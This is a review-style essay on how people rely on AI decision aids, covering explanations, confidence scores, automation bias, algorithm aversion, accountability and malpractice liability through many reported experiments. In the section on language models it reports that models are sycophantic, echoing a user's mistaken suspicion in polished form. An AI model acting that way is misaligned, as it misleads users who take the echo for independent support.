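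Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence helped people judge the AI's verdicts. That is likely, but every group could open the documents, so there was no comparison with people who couldn't. Ease of access seems to matter. In an earlier experiment they cite, people clicked on links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In this one, the documents were a click away on the same page, and almost everyone opened at least one.

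Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants guessed from the writing how reliable the sources were, treating documents with statistics as more credible.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people decide which advice to check, even though it doesn't explain the advice. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers with a score of 70% are right. A loan officer who would be right about 80% of the time on their own for a given kind of case could then accept the model's answer when the score is 95% and check it more closely when the score is 70%.

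People respond to an AI's certainty scores whether or not the scores are informative. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so the score could not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

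Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which showing confidence or the likely accuracy of each recommendation helped people tell right advice from wrong. These results are more promising than those for most explanations, but the review by Raees and Papangelis found no effect from showing uncertainty. Differences in the quality of the scores probably explain some of the disagreement. A badly calibrated score does the most harm when it shows high confidence in a wrong answer, as the trivia players found with "Willy Wonka", because it discourages people from checking the advice that most needs it.

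Explaining the uncertainty in words did not solve the problem in the fact-checking experiment. Some participants used the explanations to decide when to be more careful, but others found them contradictory, perhaps because an honest account of mixed evidence has to list points on both sides.

### Describing how the system works

The explanations discussed so far each concern a single recommendation. An organisation can also describe the system in general, including its data and how its developers tested it. Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, examined whether such a description makes people rely on the system more. Participants played the head of a toy company and forecast demand for a new product. They received one forecast from a product manager and another from a data scientist who used an algorithm, then reported how much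 weight they gave each.

In an experiment with 90 people, those who learned almost nothing about the algorithm gave its forecast a weight of 47%. A short description of how it worked raised this to 60%, and a longer one with examples and summaries had about the same effect (59%). Pinzger suggests that reliance may fall if people get too much information, but in this experiment it only levelled off. An earlier experiment with 196 people found no effect of disclosure (57% with it and 56% without), so even the initial rise needs to be repeated before anyone bases policy on it.

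The disclosure was meant to increase reliance, but there was no true sales figure to compare the forecasts with, so the extra reliance could have been good or bad. Neither a general description nor an overall accuracy rate can show which forecast is wrong.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

Most experiments show participants the explanation and measure its effect, but at work people can often choose whether to look. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender, using real $10,000 loans and an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

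Participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the risk scores but avoided the explanations. According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the research, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores and only about 45% chose to see an explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose bonus did not. The gap almost vanished when the explanations could reveal nothing about race or gender, so these participants were avoiding information that might give them a reason to give up money.

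Some of these overrides would count as under-reliance if judged only on accuracy, because the AI's prediction may have been right. But a lender has good reason to want to know that its model penalises women. Explanations can be useful for that purpose even if they don't improve forecasts, though only if they are faithful to the model and someone reads them.

A second experiment suggests that people also undervalue explanations that would help them decide. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then found out that the borrower had spent those two years on a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, they could now disregard the label; otherwise, it might still be right. Instead, the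 amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning.

### Checking the answer, not the reasoning

A useful explanation lets people check the advice against what they know or can see. "High risk because of the employment gap" is fairly persuasive by itself, but a loan officer who knows something about the gap that the AI doesn't can use the explanation to test the advice. In the maze, people could likewise compare the suggested route with the walls in front of them.

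Fok and Weld (2024), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, argue on similar grounds that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. This would explain much of why explanations have had disappointing results. An attribution or a written argument usually describes how the system reached its answer, and that description can make sense even when the answer is wrong. Paying attention to it may even distract people. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see a model's inner workings were less likely to notice its large errors.

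By this standard, the kind of explanation matters less than what the user can do with it. The loan officer can compare the debts listed in a feature attribution with a bank statement. It is harder to use the fact that seven of ten similar borrowers defaulted, unless the officer can see who those borrowers were and how they differ from the applicant. Free text is useful if it refers the user to a document, while a confidence score can only help the user decide where to look. An explanation can help a user verify an answer even if it doesn't show how the AI reached it. For example, a user can confirm that a suggested route leads to the exit without knowing how the AI found it.

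No experiment described here randomly assigned professionals to receive explanations they could check or explanations they could not, so this remains the best reading of the evidence and not an established rule. Still, an auditor can ask whether a tool's explanations can be checked. If the software flags a payment because the supplier's bank account matches an employee's, the auditor can look up both accounts. If it flags the payment because of an "unusual pattern", with a coloured bar for each input, there may be nothing to look up. Most software explains only the entries it flags, so if it misses a fraudulent payment, the auditor gets no explanation to check.

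## Why do people accept wrong advice, and what reduces it?

Automation bias is the habit of favouring a system's output over other information. It can lead to omission errors, such as when an auditor overlooks a fraudulent payment because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt such as a false alarm.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in 120 Australian medical students near the end of their training. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained exactly one harmful medicine. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the harmful medicine for another three, and missed it but flagged a safe one for the last three. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the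 researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts led students to miss many more harmful medicines, but students also missed about half of them without any help. If they reacted the same way however accurate the system was, they would miss fewer harmful medicines with it than without it as long as its alerts were correct for more than about 41% of patients. An aid can therefore cause a lot of automation bias and still prevent more omissions than it causes. The 77.8% may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone, because some students may have assumed the false alert identified the only problem on the list and stopped looking.

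People seem to have more trouble noticing a target that an AI has missed than recognising a false alarm, according to experiments by Matzen and colleagues (2024) cited in Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). But people also accept false alarms, and this can affect patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

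### Attention, effort, responsibility and fluency

People pay less attention to a system that is usually right, especially when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows that people can follow a system with a good record even when it is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.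 These gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they are larger than the harm alone. They also don't show whether the radiologists paid less attention or reasonably expected a system that had been right ten times to be right again.

Checking also takes effort. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people over-relied less when checking was easy or accuracy paid better. Deadlines make checking harder. Romeo and Conti report that in a study of 40 people by Cao and colleagues (2023), an AI's suggestion had more influence when people had less time to decide after seeing it, though less so in a spatial reasoning task. The prescribing experiment fits this explanation less well. Students were no more likely to obey a false alert for patients with eight medicines than for patients with three (64.2% against 69.2%), even though the patients with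 eight had nearly three times as much medical information. This may be because checking an alert still meant looking up just one medicine.

People may also feel that the system has taken over responsibility for the decision, which PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* calls a "mental handover". This would fit the car-pricing experiment by Matschak and colleagues, in which seeing the AI as responsible was associated with more bad switches. If the handover were a major cause, reminding people of their responsibility should help. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this with 93 people who chose among job applicants using an AI dashboard, and the reminder did not make them check more. But a reminder is much weaker than having to answer for a mistake, and Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy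 or overall performance did reduce automation bias.

Fluent output can make people feel they understand more than they do. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

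The trivia tournament studied by Gor and colleagues suggests that people respond to quotations in an AI's explanation, which predicted with 70% accuracy whether players would choose its answer. The best predictor of whether the answer was right was instead a rating of how well the explanation reflected the question, which was 76% accurate. Neither study compared fluent text with clumsy text making the same claims, so fluency is a plausible but unproven cause of over-reliance.

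### Three reviews of automation bias

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields. Its meta-analysis found that wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. At that rate, a clinician who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without advice would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice. The review linked automation bias to workload, complex tasks and time pressure, and to users' trust, confidence and experience. The possible remedies it listed were training, an emphasis on accountability, less prominent advice, up-to-date confidence levels, and information in place of recommendations.

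Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task, though many researchers at the time believed it occurred only when people had several at once. They concluded that the difficulty of verifying the system's output mattered more than the number of tasks, and they doubted that accountability alone would help.

Romeo and Conti extend the evidence to April 2025, covering 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study. They confirm that trust and task complexity are the main influences and find that professional experience protects people best, though not completely. The large study, by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), found that people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most had the best balance. A short introductory course could therefore make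 over-reliance worse, but Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not test a course.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts and were more inclined to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. People who seem to defer to a machine may sometimes be accepting what they already wanted to believe. The most common measure in the review is agreement with wrong recommendations, which also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. The prescribing experiment avoids that problem because it includes patients without alerts.

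### Is under-reliance more common?

Gor and colleagues write that a systematic review found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. They cite *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), apparently by mistake. Its abstract describes a theory of when people and AI can do better together and two experiments that illustrate it, but does not describe a systematic review or compare how often under-reliance and over-reliance occur. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) names both as main causes of poor joint performance without ranking them.

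Whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common depends partly on how researchers count. In the earlier example of 100 cases, only the aid was right in 30 and only the person was right in 10. Someone who chose wrongly in a fifth of each group would under-rely six times and over-rely twice. The two rates are equal, but under-reliance is three times as common because the better adviser gives people more right advice to reject. Gor and colleagues' rates, 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance, are also hard to compare because the 1.7% is a share of all the cases in which a team started out right, presumably including many where neither AI partner suggested a wrong answer.

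The kind of decision also matters. The same trivia teams usually over-relied on their AI partners by silencing them too late. They silenced them too early only 18% of the time, but when they did, they were early by nearly ten questions on average.

People may under-rely on advice more after committing to an answer. In the hotel experiment, participants without explanations kept a wrong first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right. The medical students, who had given no answer before an alert appeared, overrode correct alerts for 8.3% of patients and followed false ones for 64.3%. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it does show that it isn't safe to claim that either under-reliance or over-reliance is generally more common.

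### Making people think first

A remedy can reduce over-reliance just by making people more suspicious of all advice. Suppose a person and an aid disagree on 100 yes/no cases, and the aid is right in 75 of them. A warning that makes the person 20 percentage points less likely to accept the aid's advice, whether right or wrong, prevents 5 wrong acceptances but causes 15 wrong rejections. A useful remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong, so that they reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice.

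*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing, or arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. For comparison, others saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty, and others had no AI.

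When the AI was wrong, people in the cognitive forcing conditions followed it significantly less often than people who immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation or information about its uncertainty. When the AI was right, the two groups performed similarly. This suggests that cognitive forcing helped people tell right advice from wrong, although an experiment with six conditions and 199 people could easily have missed a modest drop in how often they accepted right advice.

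Cognitive forcing helped participants, but they found it more demanding, and they trusted and preferred the simpler systems. An organisation that chooses software by asking its staff which version they like could therefore choose the one that leads to more mistakes. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy mental effort, benefited most, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to those who are least inclined to check.

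*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) suggests that some people are consistently more prone to over-reliance than others. The researchers classified participants as over-reliers or not from the first half of the study. In the second half, the over-reliers did not significantly outperform both the AI and unaided people, while the rest generally did. The researchers propose giving over-reliers kinds of help that slow them down.

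Other research gives deciding first only mixed support. Romeo and Conti report that in a study by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people assessing a defendant's guilt agreed more with wrong AI assessments when they saw them before forming a view. But Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice first, even though wrong advice influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis, and they could also become too trusting later if the AI agreed with them. For these doctors, deciding first seems to have lowered reliance on good advice as well as bad.

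### Warnings, training and accuracy figures

Warnings make people check more, at least for a while. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who read about possible system errors examined the applicants' information more thoroughly. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this doesn't show that the warning improved their choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better. A general instruction to double-check did not protect the medical students from false alerts. In a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, having a second crew member made no difference, but people did better when they were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify than when they were only prompted to verify.

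Experiencing a system's failures in training may affect reliance more than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had seen the system fail during training later checked it more and relied on it less. Relying less is an improvement only if people mainly stop following wrong advice, and a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022) gives reason to doubt that they do. Romeo and Conti report that people in that study who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but also underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors.

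Training in the task itself looks better on this test. Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave some of their 40 students relevant knowledge about lending along with an AI's loan predictions, and the knowledge helped those students rely less on wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that health professionals with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations about wounds. Both results are consistent with people being better at telling right advice from wrong, but the second could also reflect other differences between the professionals, since the researchers didn't assign the training.

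An overall accuracy figure cannot show people which recommendations are wrong. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) studied students who managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, and gave them feedback about whether their trust matched the system's performance. Romeo and Conti report that this feedback did not help the students recognise wrong advice.

### Expressing doubt or supplying evidence

A language model can express doubt in words, for example by writing "I'm not sure, but". Jain and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) suggesting that such phrases may reduce over-reliance better than numerical confidence scores. Like the scores, the phrases help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, people rely less on all of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible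 AI* reports that current models cannot reliably express their uncertainty. The trivia players had similar trouble with confidence scores. When they cited the scores as their reason for a choice, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

Another approach is to give people the evidence without a verdict, much as Goddard and colleagues suggested giving information instead of recommendations. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of a fact-checking assistant on the sentences where the AI was least confident. The versions differed in whether they showed search results, selected quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Versions with verdicts and confidence scores led workers to over-rely on the AI. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

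Of these remedies, this one most clearly helped workers tell right advice from wrong, though the benefit disappeared once they had more practice. The result is consistent with Gor and colleagues' finding that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

A compromise is to break a recommendation into parts. Kupfer and colleagues compared a single score for each job applicant with separate scores for education, skills and personality. People spent less time on the part of the dashboard showing the single score, but their decisions were no worse. Detail may therefore encourage checking without necessarily improving decisions.

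### What language models change

Even trained professionals can accept a language model's mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a state-of-the-art language model gave them wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. It also analyses 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving over-reliance became more common, but so did AI incidents in general. These reports can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because nobody knows how many times people used it without incident.

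In most of the experiments described so far, people receive a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. A language model might instead produce a four-page contract summary that is correct except for the date a penalty begins. A reader could improve the wording and still miss the wrong date. Asking whether the reader "accepted the advice" is then too crude, and so is a single confidence score for the whole summary. Researchers would need to examine each claim separately, as well as what the model left out, which may matter most.

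Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree too readily with the user. If someone mentions a mistaken suspicion early in a conversation, the model may later repeat it in more polished form, and the person may take this for independent support. Deciding before seeing the model's advice could also protect people less if they tell the model what they have decided. Models can persuade people even without sycophancy, as Jones and colleagues found with their always-wrong assistant.

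Trust can also spread from one use to another. Duan and colleagues (2024), whom Romeo and Conti cite, found that people tend to carry trust learned with one AI system over to others, which they rarely do with human colleagues. This is especially easy with a language model, because it answers questions on almost any subject. A user who has found it reliable on tax law may have little reason to trust it on a valuation, but the wording of its answers won't show the difference.

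Better models make fewer errors, which gives people less practice at spotting them. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. If a model is wrong in only 2% of cases, a user has a 45% chance of seeing no errors in 40 cases (0.98⁴⁰). Over-reliance may then rise even as results improve. Suppose an older system makes 20 errors in 100 cases and its users catch half of them, while a newer one makes two errors and its users catch neither. Over-reliance on wrong advice has risen from 50% to 100%, but the number of errors that get through has fallen from ten to two. Most organisations would prefer the newer system unless its remaining errors were much more serious.

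The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments can fail together because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A person who learned a subject from the same sources as the model may find its mistake reasonable.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations test whether their staff rely on AI too much. An organisation could put a known error into an AI-written report and see who catches it before anyone uses the report. This would give staff practice with errors they might otherwise see once a year. But a drill that uses only wrong outputs rewards people who reject everything. To test whether staff can tell correct outputs from wrong ones, it would also need outputs that look doubtful but are correct.

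## How do control, accountability and incentives affect adoption?

If a bank makes its loan officers open a scoring program for every application but they ignore the score, its usage logs will show full adoption even though the officers barely rely on the program. People can also rely heavily on an aid they underrate. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored simulated flight instruments with an aid they had not chosen. They thought its prompts were right about 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six prompts that contradicted gauges they knew were always accurate.

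Adoption needs its own explanation because people often decide whether to adopt an aid before they have seen any of its recommendations, and the person who decides may be a manager who will never use it.

### What acceptance models predict

Research on workplace software has two standard models of adoption. In the technology acceptance model (Davis, 1989), people who think a system is useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, which leads to use. Venkatesh and colleagues (2003) combined this model with seven others into the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology", which has four main influences: the expected benefit to one's work, the expected effort, social influence (whether people who matter think one should use the system) and supporting conditions such as training and technical help. Supporting conditions affect use directly, because people who want to use a program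 still can't without access to it.

These models are good at predicting what people say they will do. The combined model accounted for about 70% of the variation in employees' intentions to use new software. But researchers usually measure beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire, and people who like to give consistent answers can make the link look stronger than it is. Intentions also matter less when an employer requires people to use the software.

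We can learn little from the models about what users do with individual recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, scores on a scale of trust and intentions were only loosely related to following advice. People with higher scores also made less use of the evidence behind the advice (a correlation of −0.29). An organisation that asks enthusiasts to try out a new tool may therefore be choosing the people least inclined to check it.

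### A small amount of control

People are much readier to adopt an aid if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose whether to use the model or only their own forecasts for the whole task, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

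| Experiment | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% | – |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Online | None | 47% | – |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 71% | 5.0 |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | 71% | 2.6 |
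| Online | Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | 68% | 1.3 |

Cutting the limit on forecast adjustments from ten percentiles to two had no detectable effect on people's choices, even though a change of two percentiles can hardly correct a serious error. People seem to want some control over the forecast, but not necessarily much.

People also want control over forecasts that come from another person. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The two increases were statistically indistinguishable. Being able to adjust forecasts therefore seems to overcome a general reluctance to commit to an outside judgment, rather than an aversion specific to algorithms.

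People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, 818 people tried one method for ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who could change the model's forecasts by up to ten, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who could change it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Because people chose their own methods, these differences may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly offered each person either limited or unlimited changes, and people offered limited changes made smaller errors. In the first round, they were also about as satisfied as people who could make unlimited changes.

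Tight limits on how much people can change a model's forecasts suit tasks in which people have no information that the model lacks. When people do have important extra information, large changes can sometimes make forecasts more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues studied students and online workers, and they suggest repeating the research with professional forecasters.

### Other remedies for aversion

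Letting people adjust an algorithm is one of many remedies researchers have tried for algorithm aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments and found that interventions reduced aversion slightly on average (by 0.23 standard deviations). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who received an intervention would respond more favourably to an algorithm than one who didn't about 56% of the time.

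The meta-analysis separates interventions aimed at the human, the algorithm and the context (the setting in which people use the algorithm). Changes to the context had the largest average effect (0.55, or about 65% of the time by the same calculation). Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms.

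Both approaches could also increase the use of a bad algorithm, because other people's approval is weak evidence of accuracy and redescribing the task doesn't change the algorithm. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found in five experiments with 1,167 people that a "learning" label also increased people's use of an algorithm for financial or healthcare tasks. This fits the earlier finding that people think humans are better than models at learning from mistakes.

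### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who may judge it. Accountability can make people more or less likely to rely on an algorithm. People who expect questions may examine its advice more critically and notice its weaknesses. They may also choose whatever their audience will accept most easily, which makes them more likely to follow the algorithm if the audience considers algorithms objective and less likely if the audience distrusts them.

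*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) compares two kinds of decisions that managers make. An operating decision is about what the company does, such as whether to sell a building. A reporting decision is about what the company tells outsiders, such as how much the building is worth. Managers face more pressure to justify reporting decisions.

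The 410 participants were online workers rather than managers. They estimated the value of a house that they imagined owning, either to decide whether to sell it or to report its value on a loan application. They then received a lower estimate from an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were within $5,000 of the sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice:

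| Adviser | Decision | Accuracy not stated | 90% accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Operating (whether to sell) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm | Reporting (loan application) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent | Operating (whether to sell) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Estate agent | Reporting (loan application) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Stating the accuracy rate made people rely more on the estate agent, most clearly when they were reporting a value. It made them rely more on the algorithm only when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny focus on the 10% of estimates that miss, and hold errors against an algorithm more than against a person. Another possibility is that reliance on the algorithm, at a weight of 0.72, had little room to increase. The researchers consider this less likely because the accuracy rate also didn't make the algorithm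 seem more credible to people reporting a value.

When participants didn't know the accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm much more weight for reporting than for selling. This may be because algorithms seem more objective. In a follow-up experiment with 101 people, 54% of those told to produce an objective estimate chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those told to produce an accurate one, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Participants also thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Someone who has to defend a figure may therefore choose an algorithm because it looks impartial, even if they suspect a person would be more accurate.

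The main experiment created only mild accountability. Participants didn't have to justify their estimates, and their concern about being able to do so averaged 3.82 on a seven-point scale for reporting and 3.44 for selling. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, so the results can't show whether giving it more weight led to better valuations.

Other experiments have tested whether accountability makes people use an aid more carefully. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students in the accountable group. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect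 on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. An organisation that tells people it will hold them responsible may not make them feel accountable.

### Pay and possible losses

Paying people for accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will choose the more accurate method, because they also have to believe that it is more accurate. In the laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, an average error of 17.5 percentiles earned a $2 bonus. An average error of 24.5, the average for people's own forecasts in the third experiment, would have earned $1. About two-thirds of participants still refused the model when they couldn't adjust it.

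Pay worked better in the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where people could check the advice themselves. But pay can discourage checks that serve a different purpose, as it did with Chan's loan officers.

*Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm when the decision carried a risk of loss, even though the algorithm was demonstrably better than a human expert. Like the finding by Filiz and colleagues about serious consequences, this suggests that people may reject a better algorithm when they most need to avoid mistakes.

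### Who gets the blame

Professionals may worry about blame whether they follow an algorithm's advice or override it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that a doctor who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. Others worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI.

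Experiments on malpractice cases suggest that agreeing with an AI gives doctors some protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected it. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

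| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German laypeople, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. In the 2023 American sample, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points. The two samples came from different survey panels, so the decline may not mean that attitudes changed. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts, 248 physicians also rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it (6.03 versus 5.31).

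All these cases involved an AI, so they can't show whether doctors would be safer without one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that made this comparison. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists, including one who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In that lawsuit, they sided with the patient about 56% of the time when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

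These figures give radiologists a reason to be wary of adopting an AI. If the AI finds more than about a quarter of the bleeds they miss, their average risk of losing in court for each missed bleed would be higher with the AI than without it (50 + 25 × 0.24 = 56). But the AI should also help them miss fewer bleeds, so their total risk could still fall.

Once a hospital has adopted the AI, the same fear encourages radiologists to agree with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says this in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, which covers a follow-up study. In that study, the share of mock jurors who found against the radiologist fell from nearly 75% to 53% when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice. Telling jurors how often the AI wrongly gives the all-clear can also help the radiologist. In the earlier experiment, this reduced support for the patient from a half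 to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed.

People may also hope to pass some of the blame to their adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that slightly less responsibility shifted to an AI adviser than to a human one when decision-makers followed selfish advice. The difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so an AI may be nearly as useful as a person for sharing blame.

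### More use or better decisions?

More adoption improves decisions only if the aid is better than what it replaces and people don't make its advice worse. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues allow a rough calculation. If 47% of forecasters use a model they can't adjust, with an average error of 18.2 percentiles, and the rest use their own forecasts, with an average error of 24.5, the overall average error is 21.5. If allowing limited adjustments raises use of the model to 70% and its users' average error is 17.9, the overall average falls to 19.9. Most of this improvement comes from more people using the better method. If the model's average error were 30 percentiles, the same increase in use would raise the overall average from about 27 to about 28.

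Fear of blame can also increase reliance without improving judgment. A radiologist who accepts every AI warning will miss fewer bleeds but send more healthy patients for further tests. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the radiologist's reliance level has risen, but the radiologist is no better at recognising which warnings are wrong. To find out whether a tool has improved decisions, an organisation has to record which recommendations its staff overrode and later establish whether those overrides were correct. Checking the overrides is straightforward for a sales forecast but often impossible for an audit.

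## How do auditors use algorithms, and what drives audit firms to adopt them?

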